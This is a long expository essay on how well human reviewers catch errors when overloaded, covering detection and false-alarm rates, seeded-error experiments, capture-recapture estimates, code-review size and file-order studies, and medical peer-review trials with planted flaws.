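# How human reviewers perform when there is more evidence than they can read

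## What reviewers are asked to do and how their performance is measured

Reviewers judge work they did not produce. A journal's referee judges a manuscript, an auditor judges a company's accounts, a drug regulator judges an application to sell a medicine, and a software engineer judges a colleague's change to a program. Outside experts have begun to judge AI companies' reports on tests of their own systems. All of these reviewers work from an evidence file, which is everything a reviewer receives in order to judge a claim, such as a manuscript and its data or a company's ledgers and invoices.

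Reviewers are often given more material than anyone could read closely in the time available. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs to read one properly, and C is the reviewing time available in that period. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either leave some items unread or read each one less closely. The rising volume of AI-written work makes this more likely.

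### Finding, deciding and estimating

"Review" can mean finding errors, deciding whether to accept the work, or estimating how many errors remain. A reviewer can do well at one of these and badly at another.

In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) use "inspection" to mean going through a spreadsheet cell by cell to try to catch every mistake. They distinguish this from an "audit", in which an auditor samples cases to form an opinion on how well a process is controlled and does not try to find every mistake.

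A reviewer deciding whether to accept something doesn't need to find every error, only those that matter to the decision. *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, roughly an error big enough to matter to the people who rely on them. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on materially misstated statements. An auditor may therefore give the right opinion after missing forty trivial errors, but not after missing a hidden debt that is material. Finding errors and deciding whether to accept are still related. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), which reports a trial at the medical journal BMJ using papers with deliberately inserted errors, found that reviewers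 who did not reject the papers had found fewer of the errors than those who did.

Estimating what remains is the hardest of the three, and it cannot be done from a single reviewer's findings alone. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) show why in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*. If items contain λ defects on average and an inspector notices each with probability p, the inspector's counts depend only on the product λp. Eight reported errors are equally consistent with a sharp reader of a document with ten errors and a poor reader of one with eighty. The number of findings alone is therefore not enough to judge either the reviewer or the document.

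### The basic measures

Suppose a reviewer receives fifty test reports of forty pages each, and fifteen of them contain one serious error each. The prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain an error, is 30%. She spends 80 hours on the 2,000 pages, so her reading rate is 25 pages an hour. She reports eight errors, each in a different report. Six are real, so her detection rate (the share of the errors present that she finds) is six in fifteen, or 40%. The other two are false alarms (reported errors that don't exist), both in error-free test reports.

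Calibration is how closely her confidence matches how often she is right. If she felt 90% sure of each of the eight errors she reported, she was overconfident, since only 75% of them were real. The 42 reports she passed matter more, because people will now rely on them. Nine of them contain an error she missed, so only 79% are sound. If she would have said 95%, she has misled her readers, even though she made no false statement about any page.

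A detection rate is only informative alongside a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every problem. But a higher detection rate doesn't always mean more false alarms. *do radiologists vary widely how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (OBG Management, 2008) summarises a study of 123 radiologists and 35,895 diagnostic mammograms. The radiologists' detection rates ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%, and their false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to 16%. Detection varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-alarm rates, so some were better at reading mammograms, not just quicker to flag them.

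In one trial covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, journal reviewers spent an average of just under two hours on each manuscript, whether or not they had received training.

### Planting errors

Computing a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were, and outside an exercise nobody knows that. The most direct solution is to plant errors deliberately. According to Aurigemma and Panko, the method goes back to work on software by Mills in 1972. One member of a team plants errors in a program, another looks for errors, and the share of planted errors found is used to estimate the share of natural errors found. If the second person finds eight of ten planted errors and forty natural ones, the estimate is fifty natural errors in all, with ten still in the program.

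That last step is sound only if seeded errors are about as hard to find as natural ones, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Planted errors are sometimes much easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on a system that turns plain questions into database queries. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, sixty of each, in answers labelled correct. Checks that follow fixed rules stopped every planted error of their kind, and checks that rely on a language model's judgment stopped 70 to 90%. The same scoring stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the system had produced by itself. Even the figures for planted errors overstate how well the checks work, because the checks had already stopped a third or more of the same answers before the errors were planted.

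In other cases seeded errors are harder to catch than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared 38 real faults in a European Space Agency program with faults that engineers had planted by hand in seven smaller programs. As a common baseline, they used thousands of small automatic alterations to all eight programs. Sets of test cases caught the real faults and the automatic alterations at about the same rate, but caught the hand-planted faults less often. A computer ran these tests, so the result is little evidence of how easily a person reading the code would find the same faults.

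The most useful comparison for human readers comes from Aurigemma and Panko, who used natural errors instead of seeded ones. They gave students spreadsheets that other students had built from a word problem, with 97 errors among 44 spreadsheets. The readers found 54 of the errors, or 56%, which is within the 50 to 80% range from earlier experiments with seeded errors. Error-checking software did far worse on the natural errors, with two tools producing 5 useful flags out of 970 opportunities. In two earlier studies with seeded errors, tools of this type had scored from 27% to 84%, close to human performance. Most of the natural errors were planning mistakes, where the author had the wrong formula in mind and typed it correctly, which may leave nothing odd in the cell for software to flag. People also had more trouble with planning errors, finding 48% of them against 69% of the slips in execution.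 Seeded errors therefore gave a roughly accurate estimate of human performance but greatly overstated the performance of the tools, making the two seem interchangeable.

Experimenters choose how hard seeded errors are to find, so a score reflects the set of errors as much as the reviewer's ability. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers and found the first batch useless because the models caught them too easily. He had to rework the set, partly by deleting sentences, before the best system's score fell to 71 out of 100.

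Litvak also had no measure of false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has each paper reviewed in four versions, one untouched and three with four planted errors each, and uses complaints about the untouched version to estimate false alarms. The estimate is imperfect because the original paper may contain errors of its own.

Reviewers may also behave differently in a test than they do at work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had earlier read in the clinic, and on average they had done significantly better in the clinic. A detection rate measured in a laboratory may be too low for that reason alone.

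### Waiting for failures

A second approach is to let reviewers work as usual and count the errors that surface afterwards, such as defects that users report after a program's release or accounts that a company has to correct. These errors are natural and have real consequences, but their number depends at least as much on the material submitted as on how well it was reviewed.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated an earlier analysis of the Qt software project and extended it to Google's Chrome browser. They tested whether features of the review, such as the number of reviewers or the length of the discussion, account for later defects. Statistical models that left out the review measures fitted the data as well or better. Later defects were associated with the number of earlier defects in the same component,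 its size and who had written it. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with a history of defects, so a simple comparison would have wrongly blamed the lack of discussion for defects that the history already predicted. Counts of later defects in these two large projects therefore could not show whether code review worked.

Auditing has the same problem. Many studies have concluded that the largest accounting firms deliver better audits, but these firms also have different clients, and matching on client characteristics appears to remove the difference in audit quality. *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* suggests that the matching result may depend on the matching method.

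Later failures are also visible only in work that someone approved. A journal seldom learns whether a paper it rejected was sound. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as having to evaluate with data collected under the decision system one hopes to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the medical version is verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong because only selected patients receive the definitive examination.

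Some failures are never discovered. A faulty spreadsheet usually gives a wrong number rather than crashing, as a faulty program might. This is a silent defect, a fault that passes the visible checks. In Naito's notation, if there are V items, each with a chance p of an error, and the detection rate is d, an institution observes Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). For the fifty reports above, it observes six and misses nine. If the reviewer tires and her detection rate halves, the institution observes three and misses twelve, and the work appears from its records to have improved.

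### Asking someone else to look

The remaining method is to have a second person review the same work. Any error that only the second reviewer finds is a known miss by the first, and the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by capturing, marking and recapturing animals. Suppose one reviewer finds twelve errors and another finds ten, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so her detection rate is about 50%, and her ten errors imply a total of about twenty (12 × 10 / 6). Together they have found sixteen, so both have missed about four.

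Gadrich and Katriel show that the defect rate can be estimated without knowing which errors two inspectors both found, provided that they inspect many items. The estimate is the product of the inspectors' average counts divided by the covariance of the counts, which measures how far the two counts rise and fall together from item to item. This method is less precise. In simulations with a true rate of ten defects per item, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 2.5 with 100 items and fell to 1 only with 500.

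All of this assumes that reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists variants that let errors differ in difficulty, reviewers differ in skill, or both. For these variants, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for usable estimates at four reviewers, which is more than most institutions can spare.

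No variant can count an error that none of the reviewers is able to see. If the document in the example contained ten more errors of a kind that neither reviewer thinks to look for, the estimate would still be twenty. Litvak's experiment shows the same problem among AI reviewers. Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information that a careful reader should ask for. A twelfth system of the same kind might well have found nothing new, which would have wrongly suggested that no errors remained.

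### What a clean review is worth

Most people who rely on a review want to know how safe the report is when the reviewer has found nothing wrong, which is simpler than a detection rate.

Suppose a report has a 30% chance of containing a decisive error, one that would overturn its conclusion, and its reviewer would find such an error 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The reviewer will report no decisive error either because they missed one, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or because there is none, which has a probability of 0.70. The chance of an error given a clean review is therefore 0.18 / 0.88, or about 20%. In the example of the fifty reports, without the false alarms, 44 would get clean reviews and nine of those would be faulty. The review has lowered the risk from 30% to about 20%, which is useful but a much smaller reduction than most readers would infer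 from "reviewers found no errors".

False alarms make a clean result worth less. With prior chance p, detection rate d, and f for the share of sound reports in which the reviewer wrongly reports an error, the chance of an error after a clean review is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

For a prior chance of 30% this gives:

| Detection rate | Chance of an error after a clean review, no false alarms | The same, with false alarms on 20% of sound reports |
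|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 40% | 20% | 24% |
| 60% | 15% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% | 10% |

A reviewer who objects to sound and faulty reports equally often, as in the top right cell, gives the reader no information about whether a report is sound. Even a reviewer with no false alarms would need a detection rate of about 88% to lower the risk from 30% to 5%. Overestimating the detection rate makes the remaining risk look lower than it is. If the 40% detection rate came from seeded errors that were too easy and the true rate is 20%, the remaining risk is 26%.

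Auditors argued over this arithmetic for years. Woodhead (1992), in *Audit Risk Modelling*, reports that the usual model in the United States and Britain multiplied the separate risks together, while auditors in Canada used a Bayesian formula like the one above. The product is the chance that an error exists and the auditor misses it. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, objected that readers of accepted accounts instead need the chance of an error given that the auditor accepted them, and that calculating this requires both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. In the example above, the product is 18% and the chance of an error given acceptance is 20%. With a prior chance of error of 80%, they would be 48% and 71%.

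Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, worked through a case with three layers of checking. An account has a 25% chance of a material error. The company's own controls would miss it 30% of the time, the auditor's comparison of the figures for plausibility 40% of the time, and the detailed tests 25% of the time. The chance that an error exists and all three miss it is 0.75%, and the chance of an error when no check has found one is 0.99%. The latter rose to 1.16% when Kinney allowed the auditor's two procedures false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. Layers of checking can apparently make a clean result strong evidence that the account has no material error, as long as each layer's misses are independent of the others', but Kinney doubted that simply multiplying the risks was right.

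There are four main views on what to do when a single reviewer detects only 40% of errors. One is that reviewers miss errors because they take on too much at once, and would find more if they reviewed smaller portions more slowly. Another is that expert attention is limited even for a single short paper, so institutions should expect misses and plan for them. A third is that reviewers should check a well-chosen sample thoroughly instead of trying to read everything. The last is that machines should read the whole file first and direct people to the places that look wrong.

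## How reading load affects code review

The view that reviewers miss errors because they read too much too fast comes mainly from software engineering. It is also easiest to test there, because review tools record how many lines a reviewer received and how long the review took, and experimenters can easily insert errors in a program. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a set of changes to one or more files, and a colleague reads and comments on the changes before they become part of the program.

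Small changes and slow reading should make errors easier to see. A line of code often looks fine until the reader remembers something from another file, such as the order in which a function expects its inputs. People can hold only a few such facts in mind at once, so a longer change gives them more to forget. Attention also tends to fade towards the end of a list, and a reviewer with an hour to spare will read faster if given 1,000 lines than if given 200. If these are the main reasons for missed errors, sending the same reviewers less code at a time would help them find more.

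### Fagan's inspections

The advice to read slowly goes back to 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a formal procedure used at IBM. A team of about four people inspects the code: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the program's designer, the programmer who wrote it and a tester. Each first studies the material alone. They then meet, and one person paraphrases the code aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator notes each error and moves on without letting the team discuss how to fix it.

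For operating system code, Fagan gave reading rates of 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 for the meeting. He advised holding at most two sessions a day, each no longer than two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered after doing something else. Team size is a separate matter. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Sly and colleagues (1994) set out to compare different ways of inspecting code on a commercial project.

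Fagan offered his rates as conservative figures for planning a schedule, and he did not compare slow teams with fast ones. His most impressive result came from a fast team at the insurer Aetna, where inspections of a 4,439-statement program caught 82% of all the errors found up to six months after the program went into use. The inspectors covered 709 statements an hour when preparing and 539 an hour in meetings, which Fagan noted was four to six times faster than the rates for operating systems. Aetna's program was probably easier to read, so the result doesn't justify faster inspection in general, but it also doesn't support a rate of 150 lines an hour. The 82% is also an upper limit on the detection rate, since the total excludes errors that nobody ever found.

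Reading at the slower rates takes a lot of time. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Inspection rate*, estimates that inspecting 500 statements takes up to 40 person-hours, or about 40 person-years for a program of a million lines. Most companies have since moved to lighter reviews, in which colleagues read a change on their own screens when they have time.

### The Cisco study

The best-known limits for this lighter kind of review come from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. It collected data at Cisco for ten months and finished the study in 2006. According to SmartBear's own account, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published on AgileConnection, 50 developers used its software to carry out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code.

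The number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. SmartBear therefore recommended reviewing preferably no more than 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. It also recommended reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. According to a passage from SmartBear's book quoted on mikeconley.ca, 87% of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average. A third rule, to stop after about an hour, comes from dividing the maximum size by the maximum speed, though SmartBear says that other studies support it too.

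SmartBear only observed these reviews and didn't assign developers to large or small changes or tell them how fast to read, so the large changes may well differ from the small ones in other ways. The average review covered 1,280 lines, which suggests that the data include some enormous changes. These often consist of moved files or routine edits that a reviewer can reasonably skim. Slow reading may also be a result of finding errors rather than a cause, since a reviewer has to stop and write up each one.

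The bigger weakness is that defects found per line depends on how many defects the code contained as well as on the share of them that reviewers found, and Gadrich and Katriel showed that one inspector's counts cannot separate the two. Plotting defects per line against lines per hour also creates an arithmetical problem. SmartBear's reviewers found defects at a roughly steady hourly rate, as mikeconley.ca points out, and SmartBear puts the typical figure at about 15. At that rate, someone reviewing 150 lines an hour finds 100 defects per 1,000 lines, and someone reviewing 1,000 lines an hour finds 15. The curve would therefore slope steeply downwards even if the hourly figure depended only on how quickly people type comments.

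SmartBear attributed low defect counts to poor reading when a change was long, but to clean code when the author had annotated it. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. SmartBear considered whether the notes had made reviewers less careful, read through 300 of these reviews, and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. SmartBear may be right about both kinds of change, but the counts alone can't show whether the code had few defects or reviewers missed them.

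### Small and large changes with seeded errors

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, avoided this problem by seeding errors in code that already contained a few. They asked developers to review one small and two large changes to an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. Of the 92 people who submitted the first review, 50 finished all three, and 46 of these were professionals. The reading rates and the last column below are calculated from the averages in their paper.

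| Change | Lines shown | Errors present | Average time | Reading rate (lines per hour) | Detection rate | Errors found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 8.5 minutes | 220 | 59% | 57 |
| Large B | 233 | 10 | 27 minutes | 520 | 35% | 15 |
| Large A | 490 | 9 | 24 minutes | 1,230 | 35% | 6 |

The share of errors that reviewers found was only 40% lower in change A than in the small change. SmartBear's measure, errors found per line (the last column), was almost 90% lower, mostly because change A had fewer errors per line to find. If the Cisco changes differed in the same way, SmartBear's curve greatly exaggerates the effect of size.

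The comparison of 59% with 35% is still not quite fair, because the three changes contained different errors. Baum and colleagues also compared errors of a single type, a function call with two inputs in the wrong order. The small change contained one of these, and 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found it. Change A, which was large, contained two; 19 reviewers (38%) found the first and 16 (32%) found the second. Twenty reviewers caught the error in the small change but missed the first one in Change A, while only one did the reverse.

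This is the strongest experimental evidence for keeping changes small, but it doesn't establish why reviewers did worse on the large ones. Tiredness may have contributed, since the small change always came first. It probably wasn't the main cause, because reviewers found the swapped inputs about equally often whether they reviewed change A second or third. Reading speed is a more likely explanation. Reviewers read the small change at 220 lines an hour and the large ones two to six times as fast, and across all three reviews, people who spent more time found more errors, about one extra for every 15 minutes. But they read change A more than twice as fast as change B and detected the same share of errors in both. Change A contained a lot of code that had only been moved, so lines per hour is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers read.

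Baum and colleagues also tested whether large changes overload reviewers' working memory. They measured the working memory of 45 participants with a task in which people memorise letters while doing sums. People with higher scores were somewhat better at finding errors that require combining information from different parts of the code (a correlation of 0.24), but no better at finding other errors. If memory overload explained why reviewers do worse on large changes, the performance of those with lower scores should have fallen more, but the researchers found no reliable sign of this. They could not tell whether the reviewers had been overloaded or had decided to put in less effort.

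### Splitting a change without shortening it

A team that adopts a size limit usually has as much code to review as before, split into more pieces. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2018) tested that situation with 28 professional developers and graduate students. Each participant first added three features to a small computer game to get to know the program, then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files, containing three deliberately inserted errors. Half received the changes as one pull request, and the other half received them as two, one for a new feature and one for a reorganisation of existing code.

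Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more errors. The 14 people who reviewed it as a single pull request found 20 of a possible 42 errors (48%), and the 14 who reviewed the split version found 17 (40%), a difference well within chance. Both groups took about 14 minutes on average.

Splitting the change did seem to reduce false alarms, from six in the group that reviewed a single pull request to one in the group that reviewed the split version (p = 0.03). One reviewer of the combined version, for instance, objected that only one class used a certain method, when several others did. But there were only seven false alarms in all, and the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on detection. A hundred lines is also well below SmartBear's limit, so splitting might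 still help with a change of 1,000 lines.

### The position of a file within a change

Review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically, and many reviewers follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) cites earlier work in which more than half of all reviews began with the first file shown. If attention declines during a review, files near the end of the list should get less of it.

Files that come later in a code review receive fewer comments. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found this pattern even after allowing for the number of changed lines and for the tendency of test files to come last. *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (Shape of Code, 2022) reanalysed the same data and put the decline at around 16% per file, which would leave the fifth file with half as many comments as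 the first.

Fewer comments might only mean that reviewers had already made their point, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave 106 participants a code change with five short files and planted one error in the first file and a different one in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the participants, so that the two groups differed only in the order in which they saw the code.

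One of the errors was a condition that failed to handle a borderline case. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), and when its file came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The other error was a missing instruction that let the program run on into the wrong branch. When its file came first, 52% of people found it, and when its file came last, 43% did, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Across both errors, participants found 57% of those in the first file and 40% of those in the last. They had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.1 for the last. Most did not believe that file position had affected what they found.

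The whole change was under 320 lines, which is within SmartBear's limits, so attention faded even in a review of acceptable size. The result also suggests putting the riskiest material first. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a trial with 29 expert reviewers in which moving the files most in need of attention to the top led to 23% more comments and made the reviewers somewhat better at identifying the problem files. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues kept the amount of code the same but gave some of their 48 participants information about its history, such as how many bugs each file had had before. Those participants found more of the errors. This means reviewers miss at least some errors because they don't know where to look closely, and a size limit alone would not fix that.

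### What code review is for

Some engineers object to judging code review by the bugs it catches, because it mostly serves other purposes. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), which draws on experience at Microsoft, reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. On this view, a team that shortens its changes to catch more bugs is spending time on something reviews rarely deliver. The time involved is substantial, since developers spent about six hours a week reviewing and the typical change waited a day for approval.

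The 15% figure doesn't support the much stronger claim in the Microsoft paper's title. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* replies that the share of comments identifying defects doesn't measure the detection rate. Suppose a reviewer leaves twenty comments on a change, and three of them identify real defects. The share is 15% whether the change contained three defects or thirty, though the reviewer caught all of them in the first case and missed 27 in the second. A reviewer who also comments on many other things would have a lower share without missing any defects.

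The objection does hold against using comments to measure error-finding. If half of all comments concern maintainability, the long decline in comments from the first file to the last is only weak evidence of missed errors, and the argument has to rest on the experiment. Czerwonka and colleagues also suggest that a reviewer's familiarity with the code may matter as much as the size of the change. Code authors judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. The number of files made a noticeable difference only in changes of about 20 files or more.

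### Size as a cause

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) found only a weak link between the size of a pull request and the bugs its reviewers missed. The study covered 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it was a bug fix, identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmer's description. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%, so reviewers did spread their attention more thinly over large changes. But the share of files with a missed bug rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The rate was around 60% both for pull requests of two or three files and for those of twenty or more, and it was lowest, at 35%, for those of ten files.

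Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give the reviewer too little context. That's possible, but small changes are often repairs to files that break a lot, and those files will soon need another repair however well anyone reviews them. Krutauz and colleagues had the same problem with Chrome and Qt. A measure that marks more than half of all files as faulty is also too crude to reveal a moderate change in the detection rate. The records for AI-written changes are no easier to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that trends in how people review these changes could reverse under equally defensible ways of counting.

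The evidence that size is a cause comes from the experiments. Fregnan and colleagues changed only the order of the files, so position must explain why reviewers found the borderline-case error less often when it came later, and a longer change has more late positions. Baum and colleagues found that the same people detected a much smaller share of the same type of error in large changes, though those changes were also more complex and the reviewers read them faster. Together these results make it likely that people find a smaller share of errors when they have more to read in one sitting. Neither experiment set the reading rate, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from the amount of code and how much from the speed. They also don't support a threshold at 200 or 400 lines.

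A size limit is also unlikely to help much if one person still has to read the same amount in the same afternoon, which is roughly what di Biase and colleagues tested. Reviewers would need more time for each line, and many institutions cannot spare that time.

Reviewers still miss many errors when they read smaller portions. Baum's participants missed 41% of the errors in changes of 31 lines, with no time limit. Suppose size accounted for the whole difference in detection between the study's small and large changes. In the earlier example, where a report has a 30% chance of a decisive error and the reviewer gives no false alarms, increasing the detection rate from 35% to 59% would lower the chance of an error after a clean review from 22% to 15%. That is a useful reduction, but most of the remaining risk would come from errors that people miss even when they have very little to read.

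## What peer reviewers miss in a single paper

A journal reviewer gets one paper and usually has weeks to review it, so reviewers should do well if most missed errors come from having too much to read. Medical journals have tested this since the 1990s by sending reviewers papers with deliberately inserted errors. The results are the main support for the view that experts miss errors even when they have far less to read than they could manage.

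### Seeded errors in medical papers

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

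Baxt and colleagues (1998) ran a similar test at an emergency-medicine journal. They put ten major errors into an invented report of a migraine drug trial. The 203 people who reviewed it found about a third of the errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

The largest of these experiments is the BMJ trial in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The researchers took three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance, and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. The papers were about medical records and communication, so a reviewer from any specialty could follow them. The 607 reviewers received the papers one at a time, several months apart.

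Reviewers found an average of 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. Individual reviewers varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. Time doesn't seem to have been the main constraint, since reviewers spent less time on the third paper than on the other two and found no fewer errors.

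Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can ruin a trial. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. Schroter and colleagues concluded that editors should not assume reviewers will catch most major errors.

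Training helped only a little. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package and the rest got nothing. On the second paper, the self-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained reviewers. Trained reviewers found about one more of the nine major errors, but even the self-study group missed nearly two thirds. On the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups were slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

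### The effect of a positive result

Reviewers also find fewer errors when a paper reports that a treatment worked. Emerson and colleagues (2010) wrote two versions of a paper with identical methods sections, one reporting a positive result and the other reporting no difference between treatments. They randomly assigned one version to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals, and 210 returned a review.

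Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference and 0.41 in the positive version. They scored the positive version's methods higher (8.24 against 7.53), and 97% recommended publishing it, compared with 80% for the other. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the reviewers knew they might receive a test paper during the year, but they still treated the two versions differently.

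Detection probably halved because people look harder for errors when a result gives them a reason to doubt it. Reading load cannot explain the drop, because both groups had the same amount to read. The same tendency may help explain why reviewers in the BMJ trial who did not reject a paper had found fewer of its errors. Some presumably did not reject it because they had missed the errors, but others may have decided early that the paper was good and stopped looking.

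### Whether the reviewers were looking for errors

The main objection to these experiments is that a reviewer's job is to judge a paper, not to list its faults. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, made this case in a pair of letters to Times Higher Education by her and Wells. She had reviewed a BMJ paper without knowing that it was a test with eight inserted errors. She told the editors that it had several fatal flaws, listed three and offered to list more, but they never asked. By her account, the experimenters counted her as having missed errors that she had not bothered to write down.

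Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers in their trial may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper. For those reviewers, three errors out of nine understates what they could have found. An editor who only has to reject the paper loses nothing when they stop early.

The objection that reviewers stop once they find a fatal flaw doesn't account for those who didn't recommend rejection. All three of the BMJ's test papers were bad enough to reject, but on the first, 30% of the reviewers who went on to a second paper recommended something else, as did 42% of those who dropped out. Some of them may have asked for major revisions, which is a milder mistake than approving the paper, but as a group they found fewer errors than the reviewers who recommended rejection. Finding errors is also related to reviewing well. Among 124 reviewers of a fictitious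 paper, those whose ordinary reviews got higher ratings from editors tended to report more of its flaws (a correlation of 0.53).

A more direct test is to tell people to look for errors. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of one published paper. The paper, on stem cell treatment for heart failure, contained 39, none of them planted for the test. For example, it reported 18.1% of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5%, and it described patients who had died as returning for check-ups. Critics had already complained about the paper, and the journal had its statistics reviewed again but let it stand.

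The readers found 4.7% of the contradictions. 62% of the readers found none, and 82% missed the easiest one. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure grade of −24.8. Even the researchers, who had studied the paper at length, had missed two of the 39 contradictions until readers pointed them out.

Half of the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent only 20 minutes, so 4.7% is probably lower than a journal's reviewers would manage. But readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5%.

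Many readers also hadn't done what Cole and colleagues asked. Only 78 of the 260 said afterwards that they had searched both of the paper's main tables for contradictions. Many of the others had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about what the results meant. This supports Greenhalgh's description of how experts read, since they started interpreting the results even when asked to look for errors. But failing to search doesn't fully explain what they missed, because even if those 78 readers had made all 474 finds, they would have found only 16% of the contradictions available to them.

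After readers had seen the full list of contradictions, Cole and colleagues asked them whether the paper's conclusion was correct. Of those who answered, 49% said it was not and 22% said it was. The contradictions were therefore relevant to a judgment that reviewers are supposed to make, and most readers would have made it without knowing about them.

Reviewers could find many more errors if they searched for them deliberately and knew what to look for, but even practised readers who do this miss at least half of the errors in a single report. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each searched the same 100 trial reports for contradictions, spending a median of 23 minutes on each. They and a senior colleague found 479 contradictions that all four accepted as real. The counts imply that each of the three found about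 46% of these on average, and the true rate is lower if all four missed some.

### Invented references at machine-learning conferences

The experiments on medical journals are old, but recent machine-learning papers contain a new kind of naturally occurring error that is easy to confirm. Authors increasingly write with language models, which sometimes invent references. These invented references have appeared in papers that passed peer review.

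Conferences publish much of the research in this field. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, more than doubled from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to Zong and Zhang (2026) in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*. The 2025 conference had more than 20,000 reviewers. At three to five reviews per paper, each reviewer had roughly three to five papers, a substantial load but well within what one person can read. Growth may do more harm by forcing organisers to recruit reviewers who know less about the subject. Submissions elsewhere are rising too. Naito reports that in 2026 arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month.

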